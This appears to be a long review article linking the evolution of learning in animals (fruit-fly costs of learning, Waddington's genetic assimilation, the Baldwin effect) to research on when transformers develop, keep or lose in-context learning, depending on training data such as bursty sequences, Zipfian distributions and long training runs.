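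Kawecki reports that the selected flies were also better at avoiding an odor that had come with violent shaking, although their selection had not involved shaking. Mery estimates that by generation 23, the selected flies' learning would have given them a 15% advantage over the controls in this alternating environment.

### The price the flies paid

In generation 37, the researchers tested how well the larvae competed for food. They put ten eggs from a fast-learning or control population into a small vial with ten eggs from a white-eyed laboratory strain, so that they could tell the surviving adults apart by eye color. Each vial contained 125, 50 or 25 milligrams of yeast. With 125 milligrams, about 70% of the larvae survived, and the fast-learning and control populations did equally well. With 50 or 25 milligrams, larvae from the fast-learning populations did worse against the white-eyed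 strain than control larvae did.

The larvae had no learning task in the vials, so Mery interprets the difference as a disadvantage that the flies have whether or not they ever learn anything. Inbreeding could also have weakened the larvae, since some populations had shrunk after an accident with insecticide. The researchers therefore crossed the fast-learning populations with one another, which should have restored their vigor if inbreeding was the cause, but the offspring competed no better.

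Mery and Kawecki (2004), in *An operating cost of learning in Drosophila melanogaster*, measured the disadvantage of using the ability to learn. For each of five fast-learning and five control populations, they put 50 males and 50 females in a cage and trained them every day for 24 days. Quinine made one food medium bitter for three hours a day, alternating daily between pineapple and orange, so the flies had to keep revising what they had learned. A second cage from each population had the same routine without quinine. Overnight, all the flies had only plain agar with a little yeast, because trade-offs are easier to detect in hungry animals.

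From about the twelfth day, the trained fast learners laid fewer and fewer eggs compared with untrained flies from the same populations. Training caused no such decline in the control flies, which barely learned from it. If quinine or stress had been the cause, the control flies should have laid fewer eggs too. But the experiment doesn't show that energy was the reason. Mery and Kawecki suggest that conflicting memories might also have disturbed the flies' decisions about where to lay.

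Other experiments found the same trade-offs by selecting flies for traits other than learning. In *Learning ability and longevity*, Burger, Kolß and colleagues (2008) found that flies from long-lived populations learned almost 40% less well when young, a difference that disappeared with age. The fast-learning flies also had shorter lives. Kawecki also reports that flies selected to tolerate poor food as larvae became worse learners.

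Maintaining the ability to learn does not burden every animal this much. *What are the costs of learning?* describes parasitic wasps selected for fast learning. They lived as long as wasps from control lines, had similar fat reserves and laid as many eggs. The only sign of a disadvantage was that the ability slowly declined when selection for it stopped. In guppies, whether a larger brain is an advantage overall depends on the surroundings. According to *The quick are the dead*, females selected for large brains did better in a number task but tended to have fewer offspring, yet these fish survived better when they lived with predators.

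### Why stability may not remove plasticity

Broader comparisons have usually found that the costs of plasticity are small. Researchers typically estimate these costs by comparing genotypes that produce the same trait in one environment but differ in how much the trait changes in another. If the more plastic genotypes survive or reproduce less well in the first environment, the difference is a cost of plasticity itself. *The fitness costs of developmental canalization and plasticity* (Van Buskirk and Steiner, 2009) pooled such estimates and found that the costs were generally weak. *Constraints on the evolution of phenotypic plasticity* (Murren et al., 2015) likewise concludes that experiments have not detected widespread costs.

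These estimates could be too low, because selection may already have removed the genotypes whose plasticity most reduced fitness. Many also concern body shape or growth rather than learning. Experiments can also miss a disadvantage when conditions are too easy. Testing the larvae only with plenty of yeast, for example, would have missed the disadvantage of fast learning.

Even so, the results weaken the argument that plasticity disappears in a stable environment because maintaining it reduces fitness. In a population of 1,000, a disadvantage far below a tenth of a percent has less influence than chance on which genes spread. An unused ability with so small a disadvantage might last a very long time. It could also decay even if it had no disadvantage, because mutations would damage it and selection would no longer remove them. Murren and colleagues consider such relaxed selection a more likely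 limit on plasticity than any loss of fitness from being plastic.

If animals still use learning to discover a fact that never changes, every generation makes errors and spends time discovering it again. An inborn response would avoid those errors and save that time, even if maintaining the ability to learn required no resources.

### Waddington's heat-shocked flies

In 1953 the biologist Conrad Waddington showed that a trait initially triggered by the environment can come to appear without that trigger. He called this genetic assimilation.

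A fruit fly's wing normally has a short vein, the posterior crossvein, that connects two of the long veins. Waddington kept pupae at 40°C for four hours, about a day after they had formed, and some became flies with a broken or missing crossvein. He bred one line only from flies with this defect and another only from flies that had kept the vein despite the heat. He repeated the heat treatment in every generation, and the defect became more common in the first line and rarer in the second.

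After about 14 generations, the first line also produced a few flies that lacked the crossvein without being heated. Waddington bred from such flies and obtained stocks in which most flies had the defect at normal temperatures.

Both lines received the same heat, but they differed in which flies became parents. Selection must therefore have acted on genetic differences between the flies. An inherited effect of the heat on the parents would not explain why the defect became rarer in one line.

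A simple model with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose many genes add up to a hidden tendency to lose the crossvein. Scores for this tendency have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in the population, and any fly that scores above 4 loses the vein. At normal temperatures, about 3 flies in 100,000 lose it. Now suppose heat adds 3.75 to every score. About 40% of the flies then lose the vein, and a breeder can pick out those with the strongest tendency. Without the heat, they would have looked like any other flies.

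Mating brings the relevant gene variants together in the same animals. Once selection has raised the average score to 2, heat causes the defect in 96% of flies, and about 2% have it without heat. The heat exposes hidden genetic variation to selection but does not change the genes themselves.

### Learning a combination of twenty switches

A missing crossvein is no use to a fly, and it was Waddington who did the selecting. In 1896 the psychologist James Mark Baldwin and two other authors proposed that something similar could happen in nature to useful behavior. Turney, in *How to Shift Bias*, divides this idea, now known as the Baldwin effect, into two parts. Learning first lets animals survive with an incomplete instinct by making up for what is missing. Because learning is costly, selection then favors animals that need less of it, and over many generations the behavior becomes inborn. (Some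 researchers see a possible parallel in transformers that lose in-context learning late in training.)

The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan built the first computational model of the effect in 1987. Each of its 1,000 simulated animals has 20 genes, and each gene controls a switch. Allele 1 sets the switch correctly, and allele 0 sets it wrongly. Allele ? leaves it open, so the animal can try both settings during its life. At the start, a quarter of the alleles are 1, a quarter are 0 and half are ?.

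Only the complete combination has any value, so an animal with 19 correct switches does no better than one with none. If every switch had an inborn setting, there would be $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576, possible combinations, and differences in fitness would not show which were close to the right one. A population of 1,000 trying random combinations for 50 generations would test at most 50,000 and have only about a 5% chance of finding the right one.

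Learning changes the odds. Each animal gets up to 1,000 guesses, and in each guess it sets all its ? switches at random. It stops when it has the complete combination, and its fitness depends on $k$, the number of guesses it needed:

$$w = 1 + 19\left(1 - \frac{k}{1000}\right)$$

An animal born with all 20 correct alleles needs no guesses and has a fitness of 20. An animal with even one 0 allele can never succeed, so its fitness is 1. An animal that runs out of guesses also has a fitness of 1. Fitness determines how likely an animal is to become a parent. Offspring inherit a mixture of their parents' alleles but nothing the parents learned.

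In the first generation, about three of the 1,000 animals should have no 0 alleles, and roughly one in six of those should find the answer within 1,000 guesses. A successful animal is therefore likely to appear within a few generations, and it has a large advantage over the rest.

The next table shows how the rule rewards animals that are partly right from birth. It gives the average fitness of animals with some ? alleles and the rest correct.

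| Number of ? alleles | Chance of success per guess | Average fitness |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1 in 32,768 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 7.9 |
| 5 | 1 in 32 | 19.4 |
| 1 | 1 in 2 | 19.96 |
| 0 | No guess needed | 20 |

Without learning, every row except the last would have a fitness of 1. When individuals can learn, each additional correct allele makes success more likely or faster, so selection can build up the combination piece by piece.

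In Hinton and Nowlan's 50-generation run, the 0 alleles quickly disappeared. But the population ended with about 55% correct alleles and 45% ? alleles, so the animals still had to learn almost half of the combination. Turney reports that Harvey (1993) later ran the model for 500 generations and found that the ? alleles became rarer but never vanished.

### Is learning needed to find the answer?

*Phenotypic Plasticity, the Baldwin Effect, and the Speeding up of Evolution* (Santos, Szathmáry and Fontanari, 2014) challenged Hinton and Nowlan's claim that evolution could not solve the problem without learning. Hinton and Nowlan had argued that mating would break up the right combination of genes whenever it arose, so each successful animal would have fewer than one successful offspring on average.

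The calculation by Santos and colleagues gives a different answer. In the model, an offspring takes its alleles from one parent up to a random point and from the other parent after it. Suppose the first parent has the complete combination and the second has random alleles, half of them correct. If the second parent contributes one allele, the offspring is complete with a probability of 1/2. If it contributes two, the probability is 1/4, and so on. Averaged over the 19 possible crossover points, this is

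$$\frac{1}{19}\left(\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{4} + \dots + \frac{1}{2^{19}}\right) \approx \frac{1}{19}$$

An animal with the complete combination has 20 times the fitness of the others. In 20 matings it would have slightly more than one complete offspring on average (20/19), so the combination can spread once it appears. In simulations of 1,000 animals that could not learn, it took over the population in about 17% of runs, after 174 generations on average. With a little over 10,000 animals, it did so almost every time.

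These populations started with half of their alleles correct, though, whereas Hinton and Nowlan's started with a quarter. Fontanari and Santos (2017), in *The revival of the Baldwin Effect*, returned to the original starting conditions. They also pointed out that the 1987 run had shown only that selection favors the ability to learn, and that the Baldwin effect requires the ? alleles to disappear as well. They therefore ran the simulation many times, without mutation, and counted the runs in which every animal ended up with all 20 correct alleles.

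With learning, this happened in 16.7% of runs and took 2,026 generations on average. Without learning, the estimated probability was about 9 in 100 million, extrapolated from runs that started with more correct alleles. By that estimate, learning made the outcome about two million times as likely. In the unsuccessful runs, a wrong or undecided allele had spread by chance to the whole population at one or more genes, and without mutation the correct allele could not come back.

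The two papers reach such different conclusions largely because they compare learners with different non-learners. A population without learning has a reasonable chance of success if each ? allele becomes an inborn setting chosen by a coin toss, because half of all the alleles are then correct. It has almost no chance if the ? alleles simply stop being useful, because only a quarter are then correct. The model therefore shows that learning can help enormously when correct alleles are scarce, but not that evolution generally needs it.

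Clear examples from nature of a learned response becoming inborn are hard to find. Laland, Toyokawa and Oudman (2020), in *Animal learning as a source of developmental bias*, cite killer whales. Whales in some populations learn from one another to specialize in fish or, in other populations, in dolphins or seals. These populations have diverged in genes that affect digestion and body form, which suggests that learned habits can steer genetic change. But those genes help the whales live on their diet, and the divergence doesn't establish that the choice of prey has become inborn.

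### When learning hides the genes

The table above also shows why a learned response may not become inborn. An animal with five ? alleles has a fitness of 19.4, only 3% below that of an animal born with the complete answer. With one ? allele, the difference is 0.2%. Selection between these animals is weak because learning makes up for nearly everything their genes lack. The evolutionary modeler Giles Mayley studied this hiding effect in the 1990s.

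When learning is harder, the genetic differences affect fitness again. Fontanari and Santos found that the inborn combination was most likely to take over when animals had about 250 guesses rather than 1,000. With 256 guesses, an animal with five ? alleles is about 12% less fit than one born with the answer. With far fewer guesses, most animals never find the answer, and learning no longer helps the inborn combination evolve.

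When Fontanari and Santos made the number of guesses heritable, selection didn't lead to this favorable middle. Individuals with more guesses had the advantage, so selection on individuals favored easy learning, even though it made the population less likely to reach the inborn solution.

*Model of Interaction between Learning and Evolution* (Red'ko, 2014) shows both forces in a model with 100 binary symbols instead of 20 switches. An animal's fitness falls steeply with the number of wrong symbols, down to a floor of one in a million. Animals in the first generation have about 50 errors, so without learning they are all at the floor and selection can't favor any of them over the others. With learning, each animal corrects about half of its remaining errors in each of two rounds, which leaves it with 12 or 13. Some animals then rise clearly above the floor, and because their genes also tend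 to contain fewer errors, the next generation starts with fewer.

If learning corrected every error, however, an animal born with 20 errors would end up as fit as one born with 10. A cost of learning can restore the difference. Suppose each correction reduces an animal's remaining fitness by 10%. The animal born with 10 errors then keeps 35% of its potential fitness, and the one born with 20 keeps 12%. Red'ko found that such a cost can considerably speed up the evolution of the inborn solution.

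Real flies have shown effects in both directions. In *The Effect of Learning on Experimental Evolution of Resource Preference*, Mery and Kawecki (2004) bred each population only from eggs laid on one fruit medium, orange for some populations and pineapple for others. Flies in half of the populations could learn to avoid the other fruit because it contained quinine at first. The rest never encountered quinine and could respond only by evolving a stronger inborn preference.

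At the start, the flies laid 58% of their eggs on orange. The researchers later tested the flies' inborn preference without any quinine. Among populations selected for pineapple, those that had been able to learn had evolved a stronger preference for it. After 46 generations, they laid 45 to 52% of their eggs on pineapple, compared with 41 to 43% in populations without the opportunity to learn. Among populations selected for orange, those that had been able to learn had evolved a weaker inborn preference for it.

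Mery and Kawecki suggest that the outcome depends on which flies learning helps most. Learning weakens selection on the genes if it mainly helps flies with a weak inborn preference catch up with the others, but it widens the gap if it mainly helps flies whose preference is already strong. The researchers had no data to test this directly, and it fits poorly with their finding that, in tests, the pineapple populations showed hardly any learned avoidance of orange by the time of day when they collected eggs for breeding. An insecticide accident in generation 27 also wiped out 14 of the 39 populations, including controls.

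In the same experiment, the flies evolved to learn better even though the right choice never changed. This is consistent with the fixity and reliability rule, which compares learning with an inborn response that already exists. The flies' inborn preferences were still far from perfect after almost 50 generations, so learning could help them. That advantage should disappear if the inborn preference becomes complete, but the response to selection was slowing, which suggested that the preference might never get there.

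Laland and colleagues summarize the theory in terms of a fitness landscape, where each genotype is a point and its fitness is the height. If the landscape is a single smooth hill that doesn't move, selection can move a population uphill without learning, and learning usually slows the climb by making genotypes more alike in fitness. If there are several hills, a population can get stuck on a low one, and learning can open a path to a higher one. Learning also usually speeds up evolution when the landscape keeps changing. Hinton and Nowlan's problem has only one peak, but the ground around it is flat, so there is no slope for selection to follow until learning creates one.

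A learned response is therefore most likely to become inborn if the best behavior stays the same for many generations and animals can learn it, but learning is slow or risky or takes a lot of energy. The population must also contain gene variants that bring animals closer to that behavior from birth. If learning is quick, takes little energy and nearly always succeeds, those variants offer little advantage, and animals may go on learning the same behavior indefinitely. If the best behavior changes before selection can fix it in the genes, no inborn response can replace learning for long.

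## Training data that produces in-context learning: bursts, rare items and shifting labels

A transformer's training data corresponds to the environment in which an animal's ancestors evolved. It determines which answers stay the same long enough for gradient descent to store them, and how often the context contains the answer. Chan and colleagues showed in 2022 that changing only the data can move a network from in-weights learning (IWL) to in-context learning (ICL).

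They took the idea from language rather than biology. Words in ordinary text are bursty, meaning that they tend to recur in clusters. Most texts never use the word "burstiness", for example, but one that uses it once will probably use it again. Text also contains a few very common words and many rare ones, and the meaning of a word can depend on the context. In a typical machine-learning dataset, by contrast, every item appears equally often and always has the same label.

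### Two routes to the same label

The experiments use Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets, each drawn by 20 people. The model receives eight images, each followed by a numeric label, and then has to predict the label of a ninth image, the query. In the basic version of the task, each character keeps the same label throughout training. The transformer has 12 layers and about 830,000 weights, so it is tiny compared with GPT-3.

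Training mixes bursty and non-bursty sequences. In a bursty sequence, the query character appears three times among the eight examples, so the model can read its label from the examples or recall it from earlier sequences. A second character also appears three times, so the model can't succeed by repeating the most common label. In a non-bursty sequence, all the characters are drawn at random. With 1,600 characters, the query appears among the examples in only about 1 in 200 of these sequences, so the model has to memorize labels to do well.

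Both routes give the same answer in a bursty sequence, so success in training doesn't show which one the model uses. Chan and colleagues used two tests to tell them apart.

| | ICL test | IWL test |
|---|---|---|
| Examples in the context | Two characters never seen in training, four times each | Eight different characters from training |
| Labels | 0 and 1, assigned at random in every sequence | The same as in training |
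| Query | One of the two characters | A trained character that is not among the examples |
| Accuracy by chance | 1 in 2 | Usually 1 in 1,600 |

The ICL test compares only the model's scores for the labels 0 and 1, so the model can't beat chance simply by choosing a label from the context. If anything, using these labels makes the test harder, because they belonged to other characters in training.

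The researchers also ran the ICL test with familiar characters whose labels had been reassigned. The models did only slightly better than with new characters. Brown and colleagues had left open whether a model learns a task from its examples or recognizes one from training. In this case, at least, the models could use the labels given for characters they had never seen in training.

### Four ways to tip the balance

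When all training sequences were non-bursty, the context almost never contained the answer, and no ICL developed. A larger share of bursty sequences led to more ICL and less IWL. *Is attention required for ICL?* (Lee, Jiang and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2023) repeated this experiment with 13 network designs. The average accuracy of its transformer modeled on Meta's Llama 2 peaked at 77% on the ICL test when half the sequences were bursty, 91% when nine in ten were, and 94% when all were. With half the sequences bursty, accuracy had fallen back to 62% by the end of training, an early sign that ICL can fade.

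In the biological theory's terms, bursts make experience more reliable. A circuit that looks up labels can reduce the loss only in sequences that contain the right label, and burstier data has more of those sequences.

Bursts aren't enough, because memorized labels work just as well in a bursty sequence. The number of characters also matters. When Chan and colleagues raised it from 100 to 1,600, with nine in ten sequences bursty, ICL improved and IWL declined. They then rotated and mirrored the images to get 12,800 characters, which strengthened ICL further.

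With 12,800 characters instead of 100, the model has 128 times as many labels to memorize and sees each character 128 times less often, but a single lookup circuit works for all of them. This resembles the model by Dridi and Lehmann, in which selection favors learning because there are too many situations to store inborn responses for, even though the right response to each never changes. The comparison isn't exact, because Dridi and Lehmann's animals run out of memory, whereas a network may see each character too rarely to memorize it. But rarity can't be the whole explanation, because the model with 1,600 characters memorized them much more slowly even when compared at the same number of exposures per character. The result for 12,800 characters is also harder to interpret because some of the "new" characters were rotated copies that looked identical to the originals, as a circle does, but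 had different labels.

In a separate test, Chan and colleagues gave each character several possible labels and picked one at random for each sequence, keeping it the same within that sequence. Similarly, a word with several meanings, such as "bank", tends to keep one of them within a text. If a character has four equally likely labels, a model that relies on its weights can be right only a quarter of the time, while the examples in a bursty context still show the correct label. This setup is the closest match to low fixity with reliable experience, and more labels per character did produce more ICL.

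In the extreme case, labels change in every sequence, so there is nothing useful to memorize. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026), Kapl, Maile and colleagues trained four kinds of transformer this way on Omniglot, and all four reached almost 100% on the in-context learning test within a million steps.

Chan and colleagues were surprised to find that more variation among the images of a character tended to increase ICL and reduce IWL. In the simplest condition, the model always saw the same image of each character. In others, the researchers added random noise to the image or used all 20 people's drawings. The hardest images, however, also limited how accurate either ICL or IWL could become.

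Variation makes both routes harder. To look up a label, the model has to match the query to a drawing by someone else, and to memorize it, the model has to connect every way of drawing the character with the same number. In the experiments, memorization suffered more, probably because the model can practice comparing drawings on all characters at once but has to learn the range of shapes separately for each character it memorizes. The best response doesn't change here, so fixity stays high, but storing the response becomes harder.

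### Common characters in the weights, rare ones from the context

In these experiments every character was equally common, and no model maintained both abilities. Large language models do have both. Chan and colleagues suspected that the skew of natural data makes this possible, and trained models on a Zipfian distribution, in which the frequency of a character falls as a power of its rank $k$:

$$p(k) \propto \frac{1}{k^{s}}$$

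If the exponent $s$ is 0, all characters are equally common. If it is 1, the most common character appears twice as often as the second and ten times as often as the tenth. The researchers used 12,800 characters, made nine in ten sequences bursty, and measured accuracy over the last 100,000 of 500,000 training steps.

| Exponent $s$ | Share of the data from the ten most common characters | ICL | IWL for those ten |
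|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.08% | High | None |
| 1 | 29% | High | High |
| 3 | 99.6% | Lost | Below its peak |

With a Zipf exponent of 1, the model sees the ten most common characters often enough to memorize their labels, but the other 12,790 make up 71% of the data, and for these it has to look up the label in the context. With an exponent of 3, just three characters account for 97% of the data. Memorizing their labels is enough to answer nearly every query, so there is little pressure to learn to use the context. In-weights learning also suffers, because even the tenth most common character appears less than once in a thousand draws.

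The models stored the common characters in their weights but did not memorize the rare ones at any exponent, so they had to rely on the context for those.

Word frequencies in natural languages also follow a power law with an exponent of about 1. Chan and colleagues call this match a coincidence and caution that the best exponent for producing both abilities may depend on how the model is trained.

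The model with an exponent of 1 also didn't always use ICL when it could. It did very well when the researchers compared only its scores for the two labels in the context. Its accuracy was lower when they considered all possible labels, because it was less likely to choose a label from the context at all. So a model can have both abilities without reliably using the right one for a given sequence.

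### The induction head and its sudden appearance

Transformers typically look up such labels with an induction head, an attention circuit that finds an earlier match to the current item and copies what followed it. For example, if a character appears in the context followed by the label 7 and then returns as the query, the circuit copies the 7. The circuit needs two layers of attention.

1. In the first layer, a "previous-token head" passes information about each item to the next position. The position that holds the label 7 now also contains the information that this character came just before it.
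2. In a later layer, the induction head compares the query with this information. It finds the position that followed the same character and copies the label 7 into the prediction.

The same circuit can continue repeated text. Given the letters A B C A B, it finds the first B and predicts C. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), experiments that disable induction heads show that these heads support ICL in small models made only of attention layers. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) argues that they may account for most ICL in transformers generally, but calls the case "relatively strong, though not conclusive". Most of its evidence for large models is correlational.

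Induction heads appear abruptly in training, and ICL improves sharply at the same time. Gautam Reddy studied this in *The mechanistic basis of data dependence and abrupt learning* (2024). Tong and Pehlevan describe Reddy's task in *MLPs Learn In-Context on Regression and Classification Tasks* (2024). The task replaces the handwritten characters with clusters of random points. Each cluster has a fixed label, and several clusters can share one. The test for IWL leaves the query's cluster out of the context. The test for ICL uses new clusters or swaps the labels of old ones.

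Reddy also built a model of the induction head with only three parameters, which set the attention scores directly. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (Musat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) reports that the data properties that favor ICL in transformers also enable this small model to learn. So the data's effect doesn't seem to depend on the details of a large network.

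A calculation even simpler than Reddy's model shows why such a circuit can appear suddenly. Suppose it has three parts, which pass on the previous item, find the match and copy the answer. If any part is missing, the other two are useless, so let the benefit of the circuit be the product of their strengths. Gradient descent then strengthens each part at a rate proportional to the product of the other two. If all three have the same strength $u$ and start at $u_0$, then

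$$\frac{du}{dt} = c\,u^2, \qquad u(t) = \frac{u_0}{1 - c\,u_0\,t}$$

where $c$ measures how strongly the data reward the circuit. With $u_0 = 0.1$ and $c = 1$, the strength takes 5 units of time to reach 0.2, another 3 to reach 0.5, and only 1 more to reach 1. After the first 5 units, the benefit $u^3$ is still below 1% of its final value. In the last unit, it jumps from 12.5% to 100%. The parts grow throughout, but their effect on the model's predictions is almost invisible until near the end.

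The data influence the timing through $c$. If $c$ is half as large, the circuit takes twice as long to form. Musat and colleagues derived how this learning signal depends on the data for an idealized transformer with two attention layers. In their model, learning concentrates on four components: three make up the induction head, and one stores memorized pairs. Once the memorized pairs are in place, the induction head can reduce the loss only where memory fails. Let $q$ be the share of queries about rare items, and $m$ the share of queries about common items whose answer in this context differs from the usual one. Memorization then reduces the gradient that builds the induction head to a fraction of

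$$q + (1-q)\,m$$

If both are 0.1, the fraction is 0.19, so the circuit receives about a fifth of the signal it would get without memorization. If half the queries concern rare items and the other value stays at 0.1, it receives 55%. Bursts increase the signal. If the relevant pair appears $b$ times in a long context, the gradient is about $b$ times as large.

This explains why rare items, changing labels and bursts all favor in-context learning. It also resembles the hiding effect in evolution, because stored answers make up for a missing lookup circuit and so weaken the gradient toward building one.

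The result applies less directly to the order in which memorization and ICL appear. In the model by Musat and colleagues, memorization comes first because a single component stores all the common pairs. When Kapl and colleagues trained transformers on Omniglot with fixed labels, ICL rose first and IWL followed. Learning to recognize hundreds of handwritten characters probably takes a network much longer than learning the model's idealized pairs.

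### Repetition, shortcuts and contrast

How fast an induction head forms depends on how hard it is to find the relevant item. Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, first studied a simplified model in which only one item in the context matters. Attention initially spreads evenly, so in a context of $T$ items the relevant one receives a share of just $1/T$. The model learns little from it, and because it learns little, it has no reason to pay it more attention. Slow progress on one side eventually helps the other, and accuracy then improves rapidly. If the relevant item appears $B$ times, its initial share is $B/T$, and the wait before this improvement is roughly proportional to

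$$\frac{T\sqrt{d}}{B}$$

where $d$ is the number of dimensions of each input. Twice as many repetitions therefore halve the wait.

Zucchet and colleagues found the same pattern in small transformers that had to look up a value in a list of pairs. The ability took almost five times as long to appear when the number of pairs in the context doubled, and about 1.7 times as long when the vocabulary doubled. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) also concludes that longer contexts slow the formation of induction heads. Although the circuit needs two attention layers, Zucchet and colleagues saw only one sudden improvement, because both layers learned their parts at the same time. They note that this agrees with Reddy's results.

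Repeating the relevant pair within the context made the ability appear up to four times as fast. Using two of the items more often across the whole training set, in different contexts, made it appear up to twice as fast. The second result is compatible with the finding that many rare characters favor ICL, because this task tests only lookup, and extra practice on a few items can help a lookup circuit form. In Chan and colleagues' task, a model that sees the same few characters repeatedly can memorize their labels instead. Even for lookup, Zucchet and colleagues expect more varied data to be better in the long run.

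Repetition can also lead a model to learn the wrong strategy. If the correct pair appears several times in the context, the model can do well by choosing the most frequent value without using the query. Models that Zucchet and colleagues trained with too much repetition did poorly on contexts without it, though some began to improve late in training. Chan and colleagues had guarded against this shortcut by including a second character as often as the query character.

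Malu, Malu and colleagues (2026), in *Contrast Matters*, examined a similar problem in existing language models with 1 to 8 billion weights. They trained the models further on tasks such as translating English into Lithuanian or Tamil. Each training prompt could include up to five translated sentences as examples, and the researchers varied how closely these resembled the sentence to be translated.

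Models trained with random examples got better at translating from their weights but gradually lost the ability to use the context. When a later prompt contained a closely related example, they did worse than models that had trained without any examples. Models trained with only the most similar examples used related examples well but learned less in their weights, and they usually did worse when the context contained nothing relevant.

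They were also more likely to copy indiscriminately. The researchers measured this by shuffling the translations in a context so that each was attached to the wrong sentence. A model that looks for the most similar sentence should copy the wrong translation attached to it, while a model that copies indiscriminately may choose any of the others.

The best results came from training on a mix of contrasting prompts. Some had random examples, some had similar ones, and others had random examples plus one that was likely to be similar. Models trained on this mix kept both ICL and IWL, and were among the most accurate whether or not the context was helpful. When only one example is relevant, a model has to work out which to use, which it doesn't need to do when all of them are relevant. This result does not follow from burstiness alone. However, the models could already learn from context before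 this training, so the experiment shows how to preserve ICL rather than how it first develops.

### Networks without attention

Predicting a network's strategy from its training data also requires assuming that the network can learn that strategy, much as biologists who use the phenotypic gambit assume that the necessary genetic variants exist. Chan and colleagues concluded that only transformers could learn in context. They replaced the transformer with two types of recurrent network, a basic one and an LSTM, which read a sequence one item at a time and compress what they have read into a memory of fixed size. They ran each type 30 times on the same training data with different settings, and no run performed above chance on the ICL test.

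Later experiments overturned this conclusion. When Lee and colleagues repeated the Omniglot task, 12 of their 13 designs developed ICL, at least in their best runs. These included all three types of recurrent network, which did so only when at least nine in ten sequences were bursty. The one design that never developed ICL was a convolutional network that gives each position in its window a fixed importance, whatever the position contains.

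The recurrent networks still failed on average, and Lee and colleagues attribute the networks' successes to lucky settings. RetNet, a newer alternative to the transformer, developed ICL in only 2 of 108 runs. If recurrent networks succeed about as rarely, Chan and colleagues could easily have seen no successes in 30 runs.

State-space models, which also carry a running memory but can retain some inputs and discard others, learn from context more readily. *From Markov to Laplace* (2025) tested one, Mamba, on random Markov chains, sequences in which the probability of the next symbol depends only on the current one. To predict the next symbol, a model can count what has followed the current symbol so far and add a small constant to each count, so that no continuation gets zero probability. A single-layer Mamba learned to do this, but a single-layer transformer does not.

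State-space models trained on ordinary text can also learn in context. In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025) gave language models examples with consistently swapped labels, such as "hate" for harmless text and "non-hate" for hateful text. The state-space models and hybrids learned the new rule from the examples, although transformers improved the most when given more examples.

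Multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) can also learn in context, although they have no attention or running memory and take in the whole sequence at once. Tong and Pehlevan found that on Reddy's task, MLPs moved from IWL to ICL as the number of clusters grew, just as transformers did, but needed somewhat more clusters. On another task, inferring a linear relationship from examples, both MLPs and transformers came close to the best possible accuracy with enough computing power. But the MLPs' performance fell quickly as the context grew, and with more than 26 examples they failed to learn the task at all.

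*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (Turnbull and Simon, 2026) went further and used kernel machines, which compare a new input with their training inputs using a fixed measure of similarity. A kernel machine doesn't develop internal features, so it can't build an induction head. Given seven examples of a linear relationship it had not seen in training, it still came close to the best possible prediction. This task is much simpler than Omniglot, and Turnbull and Simon acknowledge that networks that learn features can learn in context more efficiently.

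Even among transformers, some learn in context more readily than others on the same dataset. Kapl and colleagues compared an ordinary 12-layer transformer with one that ran the same four layers three times, and with one that grew from four layers to twelve during training by duplicating some of them. All three trained on bursty Omniglot sequences with fixed labels, where either ICL or IWL would work. The looped and grown transformers kept more ICL and developed less IWL than the ordinary one.

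## In-context learning fades when training runs long

How much in-context learning (ICL) a network shows can depend on how long researchers train it. Chan and colleagues ended their Omniglot runs at 500,000 steps. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) took one of the setups that had favored ICL most and trained it for up to 50 million steps. ICL kept improving for a while past 500,000 steps, then peaked and declined. The training loss fell the whole time, so the decline was not visible in the loss alone. Researchers call this rise and fall transience.

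Chan and colleagues had already seen ICL fade in runs where some contexts didn't contain the answer. That is easy to explain, because the network has to memorize the answers to those sequences. But in the long runs, every context contained three labeled drawings of the query character, so a network could have answered every training question correctly by looking up the label. Further training on the same data still replaced a skill that worked for new characters with one that worked only for familiar ones.

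The network can't have memorized whole sequences, because it was trained on at most 1.6 billion of more than 10²⁷ possible ones. But the same 32,000 drawings appeared over and over. Each of the 1,600 characters serves as the query about 10,000 times in 500,000 steps, and about a million times in 50 million steps.

In the biological theory's terms, fixity and reliability are both 1 here, because each character keeps its label and the context always shows that label. Learning then loses only because the process itself has a disadvantage, so the fade suggests that looking up a label has one too. Singh and colleagues suspect that attention never matches the query perfectly to the right examples. Some attention would go to other examples, leaving the prediction slightly uncertain, and uncertainty raises the loss even when the answer is right. Raising the probability of the correct label from 0.99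 to 0.999 reduces the loss from about 0.01 to 0.001.

### Measuring the rise and fall

Singh and colleagues describe each run by how high ICL accuracy peaks, when it peaks, and how steeply it declines afterward. They mainly use the same ICL test as Chan and colleagues, in which the labels the network has memorized for the characters don't compete with the labels in the context.

A stricter test puts the context in conflict with what the network has stored in its weights. Suppose one character had the label 23 throughout training and another had 24. The test context swaps the two labels, and the query shows the first character. A network that relies on the context answers 24, and one that relies on its weights answers 23. In shorter runs with 12,800 characters, the fade appeared on this test before the standard test showed any decline. With 1,600 characters, the networks never followed the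 context more than half the time.

### What raises the peak and slows the decline

Singh and colleagues varied the network and the data. These changes affected how strong ICL became and how long it lasted, but none of the changes in the table made it permanent.

| Change | ICL peak | Decline |
|---|---|---|
| More layers | No consistent effect | About the same |
| Wider embeddings | Higher | Slower |
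| More characters (1,600 to 12,800) | Higher | Slower |
| More drawings per character (10 to 20) | Higher | Faster |
| Zipf exponent 1 instead of 0 | Much later | Slower |
| Zipf exponent 2 | ICL never appears | – |
| Language-model embeddings instead of images | Lower and earlier | Faster |

Later results on depth are mixed. In *Reconciling In-Context and In-Weight Learning via Dual Representation Space Encoding*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained networks for 100,000 steps and measured 84% accuracy on the ICL test with 12 layers but only 50%, no better than guessing, with four. But in longer runs by Kapl and colleagues, a four-layer network kept more ICL than an ordinary 12-layer one. A third network, which grew from four layers to 12, ended up with a similar amount of ICL to the four-layer network, so it may have kept its ICL because it started out shallow.

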